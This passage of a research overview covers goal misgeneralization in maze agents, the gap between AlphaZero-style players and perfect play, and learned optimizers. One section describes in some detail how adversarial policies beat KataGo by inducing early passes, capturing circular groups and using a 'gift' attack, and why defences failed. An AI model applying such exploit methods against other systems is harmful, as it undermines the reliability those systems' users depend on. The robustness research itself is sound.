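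When the cheese was usually in the corner, agents trained with domain randomization went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere, until about 10% of training mazes had the cheese outside the corner. In a variant where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, exceptions in about 1% of mazes were enough to prevent the equivalent error. Longer training was a poor substitute for more exceptions. In the dish mazes, domain randomization performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

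All the regret-based methods solved the corner mazes when 1% of levels were exceptions, and some needed fewer. ACCEL did best when it could calculate regret exactly. With exact regret, it succeeded in all three environments at every nonzero share of exceptions tested, down to one level in 100,000. When training contained no exceptions, it succeeded only if its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese.

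The methods that had to estimate regret were less reliable. They compared the agent's current average score with its best score so far on the same level. In the keys-and-chests mazes, this made ACCEL worse than domain randomization. When chests are rare, an agent seldom gets a high score by chance, so its best score was too low and the estimated regret was too small. Performance maps also showed blind spots, cheese positions where an otherwise successful policy failed. Opponents have found blind spots in superhuman Go programs as well.

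The best results thus depended on an exact oracle. For the cheese mazes it was a shortest-path algorithm, and for keys and chests it was a program that checked 21,600 possible orders of collection per maze. An engineer who has such a program can already solve the task. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because computing it requires the optimal policy. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states that, under certain conditions on the reward, the agent is guaranteed to be able to solve every solvable level if it and the adversary reach an equilibrium where neither can gain by changing strategy. In practice the networks may never reach one, and some of those that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained did not, so the guarantee did not apply to them.

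The approach also assumes two things about the training environment. First, developers can train on distinguishing levels once the adversary has identified them, which is plausible in a simulator but less so for events nobody has thought to simulate. Second, the reward is correct on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in these rare cases. An adversary could then concentrate training on the reward's mistakes, so a method for closing the learning gap might increase the effect of a specification gap or a checker gap.

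### Which goals do agents learn?

When the training data fit several goals, something else has to determine which one the agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to favour proxies that are easier to detect than the true goal or that give more frequent feedback. Keys are such a proxy, since an agent finds them more often than it opens chests. The dish experiment gives more direct evidence. In its main version, the agent's input contained the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When the input contained the dish's position only once, all methods became fairly resistant to the proxy. The extra copies made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

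In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained some of the agents to reach a different object, and some agents also saw worthless distractor objects. They tested each of the 298 agents 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

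Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross mostly sought crosses, although one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects. Crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Langosco and colleagues had found a preference for colour over shape. When they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. So networks do not always prefer shape, and the outcome probably depends on the particular images and network.

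Agents' preferences also depended on their training history. They kept seeking features of their first goal even after a second training stage in which those features no longer earned reward. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Brown and Young explain this with a small model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training adjusts the values of the current goal's features until they add up to a target.

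In a simplified version, all features start at 0, learn equally fast and do not affect one another, and the target value is 1. Training on a blue cross gives "blue" and "cross" a value of 0.5 each. If the next goal is a red cross, it already has a value of 0.5 from "cross", so training adds only the other 0.5. This raises "cross" to 0.75 and "red" to 0.25, while "blue" stays at 0.5. The agent now values blue more than red, although red is a feature of its current goal and blue is not. If it had trained only on the red cross, "red" would have reached 0.5.

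The full model lets features differ in how fast they are learned and affect each other's values. Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict the choices of agents with two. Its average error (the KL divergence between predicted and observed choices) was 0.185, compared with 0.378 when assuming all outcomes were equally likely. A version without the order of the stages fitted the full data almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation. The study used one type of network and one training algorithm, only in mazes, and trained each agent once. Its results support the idea that learned goals can be predicted from training, but they do not show which goals a larger system would learn.

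### Is "goal" the right word?

A sceptic could say that these agents have no goals and have merely failed to generalize. An image classifier that recognizes cows by the grass around them makes a similar mistake, and people don't usually describe it as pursuing grass. Some evidence supports this view. An agent that chases pictures of keys it already owns seems to be reacting to an image more than trying to collect keys.

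The CoinRun agent was also internally inconsistent, because no single goal describes both its actor, which chose moves, and its critic, which estimated future reward. In 950 images, the critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases where the agent reached it. "Get to the wall" therefore describes the critic but not the actor, which is better described by "move right".

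Langosco and colleagues use "goal" in a behavioural sense and say that their work does not demonstrate an internal search for good outcomes. Under their definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and, on average,

p_agent(path) > p_device(path).

Here p_agent is the probability of the observed path if the policy is aiming at some goal, averaged over possible goals. p_device is the path's probability if the policy follows a fixed rule for reacting to observations, averaged over possible rules. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that wandered at random unless it came across a memorized route.

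This supports the definition more than it supports the claim about CoinRun. The researchers built the paths by hand to imitate each kind of failure, and the fixed rules could react only to the square directly ahead. They acknowledge that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments and that sensible starting probabilities for different goals are hard to choose. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition does not specify what counts as low reward.

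Brown and Young provide better evidence that goals are a useful description of trained agents. They gave each object a score for each agent and modelled its choices as

P(A over B) = σ(score(A) − score(B)),

where σ turns a difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted which object it would choose more often in 90% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties. Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences among objects they had never been rewarded for reaching. A policy that had simply broken down outside its training environment would not be so predictable.

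"Goal" is therefore a reasonable word for a pattern in behaviour that helps predict what an agent will do next, but the experiments do not establish anything stronger about the agent's internals. The choice of word does not affect the agent's regret. The distinction between competent and incompetent failure does matter in practice, because an agent that competently heads for the wrong place can reach it, whereas one that gets stuck usually does limited harm.

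## How close do trained game players come to perfect play?

Board games let researchers test much stronger systems than the small agents in those mazes, on an objective with little ambiguity. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and a short program that implements the rules can determine the result. A game-playing network can only make legal moves, whereas a language model that plays chess through a computer may be able to edit the file that stores the board. These features make a specification gap or a checker gap unlikely, so a player that fails to win a won position has a learning gap.

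For some games, a solver can work backwards from finished positions and compute exactly the best result each player can force from any earlier one. Researchers can then measure the regret of every move (how far it falls short of the best move), which is impossible for most objectives.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero, a method from the company DeepMind, produced superhuman players of chess, shogi and Go from nothing but the rules. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, set out how it works. A neural network with parameters θ takes a position s and outputs

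(p, v) = f_θ(s),

where p gives each move a probability and v, a number between −1 and 1, estimates the result for the player to move.

Before each move, the program runs hundreds or thousands of simulations, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move a with the highest

Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

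Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after this move, P is the network's probability for it, N counts visits, and c is a constant. The second term directs the search towards moves with high probability and few visits. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes this value in the averages of all the moves that led there. If the game is over, the program uses the true result instead. After the last simulation, the program favours the moves with the most visits.

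AlphaZero trains by playing against itself. For every position it stores the share of visits π(a) that each move received and the final result z of the game. Gradient descent then lowers

(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large weights. This moves v towards the actual results and p towards the choices of the search. Since the search looks further ahead than the network alone, its choices are usually better, and a better network in turn improves the next round of search.

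The rules give the exact consequences of each move, but the search relies on learned estimates wherever it stops before the end of the game. The network can also keep the search from trying a good move. If c is 1 and the network gives a move a probability of 0.001, the second term is only about 0.03 after 800 simulations, so the search will not have tried that move if some other move has kept an average value above 0.03.

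### Strong play without perfect play

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style players on two games for which they had solvers. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high, and the first to line up four of their own wins. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid, along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left corner loses.

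Kong and colleagues compared the standard method with a version that also learned from the solver. The second version penalized the network for giving a low probability to the solver's best moves, and left the search and self-play unchanged. They then used the solver to check 60 complete games per version and a few dozen positions reached by random legal moves.

| Game and training | Correct moves in full games | Games without a mistake | Correct moves in sampled positions |
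|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, standard | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 (58.9%) |
| Connect Four, with solver | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |
| Chomp 9×10, standard | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 (50.0%) |
| Chomp 9×10, with solver | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 (100%) |
| Chomp 10×11, standard | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 (40.0%) |
| Chomp 10×11, with solver | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 (82.9%) |

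The standard players made mistakes early. On both Chomp boards, their opening move was a mistake in all 60 games. The 10×11 board has only one winning opening. In Connect Four, they made their first mistake at about the second move on average. In one game, the first player opened in the second column from the right, which turned a winning position into a losing one.

Some of the Connect Four moves counted as mistakes still kept the best available result. The solver ranks faster wins higher, so a move that wins more slowly counts as wrong. On its second turn in the same example game, the second player could have forced a win with the 40th of the 42 discs, but chose a move that forces one only with the 42nd. The figure of 78.5% therefore understates how often the player kept the best available result. The Chomp figures do not have this problem, because every winning move counts as correct.

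On square Chomp boards, the standard player made no mistakes in its example games. These boards have a simple winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, leaving one row and one column of equal length, and then answers each move in the row or column with the same move in the other. Nobody knows a comparably simple strategy for the 9×10 or 10×11 board.

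Kong and colleagues think the standard training signal, the result of the game, may be too weak. The result depends on both players' later mistakes, so it can mislabel an earlier position. In 14.4% of the Connect Four positions that were lost under perfect play, the side that should have lost went on to win. On the rectangular Chomp boards, this share was 3% to 4% for the standard player. However, these games came from fully trained networks, and earlier versions may have produced more wrong labels.

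Learning from the solver helped most on the 10×11 board, but even there the player chose a wrong move in 6 of the 35 sampled positions. The same network played both sides in the 60 perfect games, so those games covered only positions that its own moves led to. Kong and colleagues suggest that training on near-perfect games may have left the network unprepared for positions that such games never reach.

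Each Chomp network trained on 7,000 games and each Connect Four network on 14,000, whereas DeepMind's original runs used tens of millions. The results therefore do not show how well the networks would play after much longer training.

### Why some simple games are hard to learn

Chomp is an impartial game, meaning both players have the same moves available in any position. The best-known impartial game is Nim. Players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To play perfectly, a player writes the heap sizes in binary and counts the ones in each column. The position is lost for the player to move if every column has an even number of ones, and won otherwise.

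For example, heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001 in binary. From left to right, the columns contain one, two, two and five ones. Two of these counts are odd, so the player to move can win. Taking the whole heap of nine changes the counts to zero, two, two and four, which are all even, so the opponent is in a lost position.

The Sprague–Grundy theorem extends this idea to every finite impartial game. It gives each position s a number

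G(s) = mex{G(s′) : s′ can be reached from s in one move},

where mex is the smallest non-negative integer missing from the set. A position is lost exactly when G(s) = 0, so a perfect player moves to a position with the number 0 whenever one is available. The Chomp solver computes these numbers.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained AlphaZero-style players on Nim and found that the players could handle fewer than 10 heaps, far short of the 50 or more one might expect. They attribute this mainly to parity, or whether a count is even or odd. If part of a Nim position is covered, the rest has no correlation with who is winning, so gradient descent lacks the partial hints it can usually build on in chess or Go.

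Self-play makes this worse, because early games between weak players produce many wrong labels. Zhou and Riis report that even a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network's accuracy on parity to the level of random guessing. The network's value estimates then don't help the search, and the search produces poor training targets. A network with hand-set weights can compute parity perfectly, so for boards of a fixed size the obstacle is learning the function rather than representing it.

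Riis proposed showing the network several recent positions at once, since in Nim these reveal how the heaps have changed. Kong and colleagues tried this on Chomp with the last three positions, but it did not help. The share of correct moves was 48.3% on the 9×10 board and 46.3% on the 10×11 board. A move in Chomp can remove a large block of squares, so the recent positions do not show a simple local change.

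Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which wins from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the right move in any legal position. Search can turn a poor network into a champion. Grupen and colleagues showed this in tic-tac-toe, which has few enough legal positions to check them all. Their AlphaZero player learned to play optimally against a perfect opponent, but its network sometimes confidently predicted a loss in winning positions. The errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited in training.

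In some positions the network even gave a high probability to the winning move while predicting that the player would lose. The training loss does not require p and v to agree. A tic-tac-toe game lasts at most nine moves, so the search soon reaches finished games, where the rules determine the true result. In longer games, the search must rely on v much more often.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

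Nobody has solved Go on the full 19×19 board. David Wu created KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that trains in the style of AlphaZero. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he says that rigorous proofs of optimal play reach only boards of about 5×5, and he describes KataGo's analysis of the 7×7 board as a strong guess. KataGo's published opening book for 9×9 is still changing. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), most lines rated as draws stayed stable, but some other evaluations moved a lot.

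Without a solver, researchers cannot count KataGo's mistakes on the full board, but they can look for an opponent that beats it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained networks solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, but it could not see the network's weights.

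The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules KataGo had trained on. Human players would normally agree to remove the adversary's dead stones, and KataGo would then have won. Wang and colleagues therefore added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still change the outcome. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

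They trained another adversary against the protected version, and this one won by capturing stones. It got KataGo to build a large group that looped back on itself, then captured the whole group. KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million simulations per move, which can take more than an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

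The adversary lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from its games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

Game theorists measure this weakness as exploitability. Let u(π, σ) be the average result of policy π against opponent σ, and let v⋆ be the result that a perfect player can guarantee. The exploitability of π is

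v⋆ − min u(π, σ), over all opponents σ.

Exploitability is worst-case regret over opponents instead of inputs, but it compares π with what a perfect player could guarantee, not with the most anyone could win against a weak opponent. If wins count as 1, losses count as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, a perfect player averages at least 0.5 against anyone. KataGo averaged 0.027 against the adversary at 4,096 simulations, so on those assumptions its exploitability is at least 0.473 out of a possible 0.5, even though its results against ordinary opponents are excellent.

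Idealized versions of self-play provably lead to an unexploitable player, but KataGo's training evidently did not produce one. Wu suspects that its network learned rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups. For example, an eye (an enclosed empty point that helps a group survive) is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four diagonal points. This rule can fail for a group that forms a loop. Such groups are rare in self-play, so the error seldom made KataGo lose a game in training.

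### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with circular groups. The original adversary soon won hardly any games, but after further training against the new networks it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One of the others alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The other replaced the convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer.

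The table lists how often newly trained circular attacks won. The 27% figure is from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the organisation FAR.AI.

| KataGo version or defence | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original 2022 network | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Added circular positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added circular positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
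| Added circular positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence failed against a new attack, though some increased the computing power an attack required. The nine-round method resembles minimax regret training, since it repeatedly searches for whatever the current player handles worst. Its final version beat every attacker from earlier rounds, yet the last attacker had needed only 26% as much computing power to train. The transformer, a separate program that Tseng and colleagues trained from scratch, also failed, so convolutional networks are not the sole cause of the weakness.

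An attack gives only a lower bound on exploitability. Against the final nine-round version, another new attacker won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096, while the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536. Someone who had tested only the new attacker might have wrongly concluded that more search solved the problem.

Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to circular groups. In the "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations, but was less effective when KataGo searched more.

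Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the circular positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. Circular groups can differ in size, eyes and surrounding stones, in too many combinations for anyone to add them all to the training data. People usually grasp the idea after a few examples, but the network seems to need examples of nearly every variation. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks faster or training against a varied population of opponents, but have not shown that either would work.

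KataGo itself has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. This is an improvement in ordinary play. It is still an open question whether new circular attacks can beat these networks.

In July 2026, the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1, as 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reported. Shin had a two-stone head start, and KataGo had at most 20 seconds per move. The deciding game was a quiet contest over territory, and the evaluation at its start gave Shin a 99% chance of winning. Even a perfect player can lose from such a position, so we can learn little from the match about how far KataGo is from perfect play.

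### Search inside the network

AlphaZero's programmers wrote its search by hand, but networks can also learn to look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero without the program's usual tree search. They found that the network's internal activity represents future moves and that these representations affect which move it chooses. In positions with a single clear best line, a simple classifier could use this activity to predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

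Thomas Bush and colleagues reported similar evidence in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They examined a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network's activity encoded the routes the player and the boxes would take, and altering that activity changed what the player did.

These findings are evidence of planning, but they don't establish what criterion the network uses to choose between possible futures. In most chess positions, a search for a win and a search for positions resembling those that won in training would choose the same move, much as the coin and the end of the level coincided in CoinRun. To determine which search the network performs, researchers would have to locate its criterion inside the network and test it in positions where the two searches lead to different moves.

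KataGo's search is ordinary program code that anyone can read, and it is an optimizer even in the strict sense that Hubinger and colleagues use. But it selects moves using a learned estimate of the chance of winning, which is a proxy for winning. The estimate is accurate enough for superhuman play, but it is inaccurate when a large group of stones forms a loop. In those positions, more search often finds a move that has a higher estimated chance of winning but still loses the game.

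## Can an optimization algorithm itself be learned?

AlphaZero combines a hand-written search algorithm with a learned estimate of winning chances. Learned optimizers reverse this, in that ordinary code computes the objective and training produces the procedure that searches for better candidates. In most of this research, the candidate is a neural network and the objective is its training loss, so one network learns to train others.

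### A trained rule for updating parameters

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a step size from the parameters, and most engineers use hand-designed refinements of this rule. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to set that parameter's step. AdamW also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Muon works on whole weight matrices, and adjusts a running average of the gradients so that the update is about equally strong in all directions.

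A learned optimizer replaces the rule with a small neural network g:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + g(∇f(θₜ), hₜ; φ).

Here f is the function to minimize, θₜ is the candidate after t steps, hₜ summarizes earlier gradients, and φ stands for g's own parameters. The idea goes back to the 1980s and 1990s, and Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) gave it its modern form in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*. They chose a distribution of functions and adjusted φ to minimize

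J(φ) = E[w₁f(θ₁) + … + w_T f(θ_T)],

where E averages over the functions and the weights w determine how much each of the T steps counts. J is the meta-objective. If only the last weight is above zero, J is the average final loss. Andrychowicz and colleagues set all the weights to 1 instead, because a signal that comes only from the last step makes training inefficient.

The network g receives the slope of f at the current point and turns it into a step, but it contains no description of f. If an engineer edits f, the slopes and therefore the steps change without retraining. But training fitted φ to functions from one distribution, so the same rule is not guaranteed to lower a function of another kind.

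Suppose every training function is f(x) = ½x². Its gradient is x, so the rule "subtract the gradient" reaches the minimum at 0 in one step, and no rule can do better. On f(x) = 1.5x², the gradient is 3x, and the same rule turns x into −2x. Starting from 1, it moves to −2, 4 and −8, and after 20 steps it is about a million away from the minimum, even though every gradient is exact.

A learned optimizer's performance inevitably depends in part on its training distribution. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite the No Free Lunch theorems, which imply that no search method beats random search on average over all possible functions on a finite set. A method that does better than random search on some functions must therefore do worse on others.

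The researchers' own optimizer learned, in runs of 100 steps, to train a small network to recognize handwritten digits. It beat Adam and three other hand-designed optimizers, even though the researchers had tuned those optimizers' step sizes. It also did well in runs of 200 steps and on networks with twice as many units or a second hidden layer. When the researchers replaced the network's sigmoid units with ReLU units, which respond differently to their input, the learned optimizer failed. This is a learning gap, because the loss and its gradients were computed the same way as before.

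### Why short runs favour early progress

The weights and the length of the training runs affect which rule scores best. Suppose rule A lowers the loss to 1 immediately and keeps it there, while rule B stays at a loss of 2 for 50 steps and then drops to 0.5 and stays there. In a run of 100 steps with equal weights, A has a total loss of 100 and B has a total of 125, so A scores better on J although B ends with a lower loss. B scores better only in runs of more than 150 steps. If engineers care about the final loss, the equal weights create a checker gap.

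Long runs take a lot of compute and give a poor training signal. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients in a network, works backwards through every step of the run, and over many steps the gradients tend to explode or vanish. Andrychowicz and colleagues limited backpropagation to 20 steps. Many later systems use evolution strategies instead. Their developers make two copies of the optimizer, add a small random change to φ in one copy and subtract it in the other, use each copy to train the same network, and move φ towards the copy with the lower loss.

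*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) describes a further bias, toward early steps. Each run normally starts from random parameters, so every run includes the early steps but only long runs include late ones. Early steps also give a cleaner signal, because errors have had less time to accumulate. A common scheme picks run lengths evenly on a logarithmic scale. With lengths between 100 and 2,000 steps, half the runs last less than 450 steps, and only 23% last more than 1,000.

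### VeLO and an independent test

Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google tried to overcome these problems by scaling up training. They used about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips) to train the optimizer *VeLO* (2022) on a wide variety of tasks. They let every run finish and used the final loss as the meta-objective, which led to lower final losses than using the average loss. VeLO receives the planned number of steps as an input, and the loss often falls sharply just before the end of a run, though it can level off or even rise midway through.

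On each of 83 small tasks similar to those it was trained on, VeLO was faster than Adam with a tuned step size, and on about half of them it was more than four times as fast. It did worse on tasks unlike its training, falling behind hand-designed optimizers on models with more than about 500 million parameters and in runs that approached or exceeded 200,000 steps. In one reinforcement learning task, Metz and colleagues used VeLO to train a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for moving to the right. Under one of the two training methods they tried, the robot learned only to stand still.

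*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared the learned optimizer VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers at their default settings. After the same number of steps, VeLO had the lowest training loss on only one of four tasks. Users also had to tune the planned number of steps they entered into VeLO. On one task, VeLO reached the target training loss in time only when the researchers entered 75% of the steps that fit into the time limit, and on another only when they entered the full number.

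### Learned optimizers in 2026

Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) took nearly the opposite approach in *Celo2*. They trained a tiny network for 4.5 GPU-hours on four image classification tasks, with the images shrunk to 8×8 pixels, and used hand-written code for several parts of the update. The network outputs only a direction for the update. For weight matrices, the code then applies the same adjustment as Muon. It rescales the result to a standard size and multiplies it by a step size the user chooses. AdamW updates biases and similar parameters.

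Celo2 remained stable on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times as large as the networks it had trained on, and reached a lower loss than tuned AdamW. On a language model with 124 million parameters, Muon did slightly better than the default version of Celo2, with a final validation loss of 3.356 compared with 3.368. Moudgil and colleagues also tested a version of Celo2 that multiplied updates to the hidden layers by 0.2, as their Muon baseline did. The only remaining difference was that Muon adjusts a running average of gradients, while Celo2 adjusts the output of its learned network. This version led for most of the run but finished with a loss only 0.0005 lower than Muon's, so the learned part added almost nothing to the final result on this task.

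In July, Huang and colleagues published ELO, a training method that addresses the bias towards early steps. After each run, the program saves the state with the lowest loss, since the loss levels off or gets worse after that point. The next run has an 80% chance of resuming from a saved state instead of starting afresh. Resuming from saved states alone made training unstable, because the optimizer was trained on late steps before it had learned to make reliable updates. Huang and colleagues therefore trained it to imitate AdamW or Muon at first, and gradually shifted the meta-objective from imitation to the loss.

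They applied ELO to Celo2 and to a simpler learned optimizer, small_fc. The table lists the accuracy of two image classifiers after 50,000 training steps on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, tuned | 75.81% | 74.03% |
| small_fc | 65.31% | 32.10% |
| small_fc with ELO | 74.08% | 75.15% |
| Celo2 | 75.76% | 75.86% |
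| Celo2 with ELO | 76.11% | 76.42% |

The optimizers do not directly optimize accuracy on new images. The learned ones tended to overfit with the image distortions that suited AdamW, and they needed stronger distortions to reach their best accuracy. Celo2 with ELO had a lower validation loss than both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon had the lowest loss at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers transfer less well between model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

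*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, October 2026) restricts the network in a different way. The program stores averages of past gradients over separate periods, the first covering 1 step and the later ones up to 2, 4, 8 and so on. For each group of parameters, the network sets a weight for each average, and the update is minus the weighted sum. The network can therefore only recombine past gradients. This does not guarantee progress, because a step against an old gradient may now increase the loss.

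Training took 0.87 GPU-hours on networks with at most 8,450 parameters. Choi and colleagues then tested the optimizer on 12 new tasks without adjusting it.

| Task | Learned optimizer | Adam, standard settings | Best tuned hand-designed optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny, loss (lower is better) | 3.462 | 3.781 | 3.636 (Adam) |
| GPT-Tiny, loss (lower is better) | 4.280 | 4.285 | 4.246 (AdEMAMix) |
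| Vision transformer, accuracy | 31.15% | 25.36% | 33.49% (AdamW) |
| Nine graph networks, mean accuracy | 76.44% | 73.78% | 76.22% (gradient descent with momentum) |

For the two language models, Adam updated the first and last layers. When the learned optimizer updated every layer, the losses rose to 3.755 and 4.330, worse than with tuned Adam. Tuned AdamW beat the learned optimizer on the vision transformer, but the search for its settings took 7.52 GPU-hours, more than eight times as long as training the learned optimizer. VeLO beat both on that task with 35.20%, while Celo2 with its recommended settings reached 15.88%.

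Small learned optimizers can thus work far outside their training distribution, but which optimizer performs best still depends on the task, the model size and the amount of tuning. Developers of large models have so far adopted Muon, the hand-designed alternative. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, two large Chinese language models, were pretrained with it.

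### Adding a guarantee with an exact test

None of these results proves that a learned optimizer will lower the loss on a new function. *Deep FlexQP* (2025) calls formal guarantees for learned optimizers an open challenge. Some researchers have derived bounds that hold with high probability for new functions from the training distribution. Such bounds correspond to the average-case standard of faithfulness. *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (2026) notes that researchers restrict what the network may predict in order to prove that learned updates converge.

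One such restriction is a test that each learned step has to pass. In *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022) compute one candidate with the learned optimizer and another with ordinary gradient descent, then keep the one with the lower loss. The rule that diverged on f(x) = 1.5x² can be paired with gradient descent with a step size of 0.1. From x = 1, the learned candidate is −2, with a loss of 6, and the gradient candidate is 0.7, with a loss of 0.735, so the method moves to 0.7. On f(x) = ½x², the learned candidate is 0, with a loss of 0, and the gradient candidate is 0.9, with a loss of 0.405, so the method takes the learned step and reaches the minimum in one step.

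Their theorem applies to functions that are smooth and strongly convex, which means that the curvature stays below some limit L and above some positive limit m. Such a function has a single minimum, and the method converges to it if the gradient steps are small enough. The core of the argument is short. For a gradient step of size 1/L,

f(z) − f⋆ ≤ (1 − m/L)(f(x) − f⋆),

where f⋆ is the minimum value. The method prefers y only if f(y) < f(z), so the same bound holds for whichever candidate it keeps. The proof uses no property of the learned optimizer, which could just as well output random numbers. The guarantee comes entirely from the gradient step and the comparison.

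In their experiments, Vítků and colleagues estimated the loss from 10 small batches of data because computing it on all the data would have taken too long. The unguarded optimizer began to diverge after about 1,000 steps. The guarded version kept improving, but on one new dataset it too began to diverge after 20,000 steps. The researchers suspect that the two losses had become so similar that random error in the estimates often decided the comparison. This would be a checker gap, which the theorem does not cover because it requires an exact comparison.

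A strict comparison at every step can also reject useful moves, since some learned optimizers get worse for a few steps before they improve. Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020) use a more lenient test in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*. Let T(x) be the point that a standard method would reach from x. At a solution the standard method stays where it is, so the distance ‖x − T(x)‖ is zero there and measures how much remains to be done elsewhere. They accept a learned candidate y if

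‖y − T(y)‖ ≤ αρ,

where α is less than 1 and ρ is a reference value based on earlier distances. Otherwise, the method moves from x to T(x). The reference value changes only after a sufficient improvement, so the distance may grow for a while in between.

Their convergence theorem has four conditions:

- The problem has a solution, and the solutions are exactly the points that T leaves unchanged.
- T is averaged, meaning that it moves each point part of the way towards the output of a map that never increases the distance between two points.
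- The distance ‖x − T(x)‖ grows without limit as x moves away from the origin.
- If the method accepts infinitely many learned steps, ρ goes to zero.

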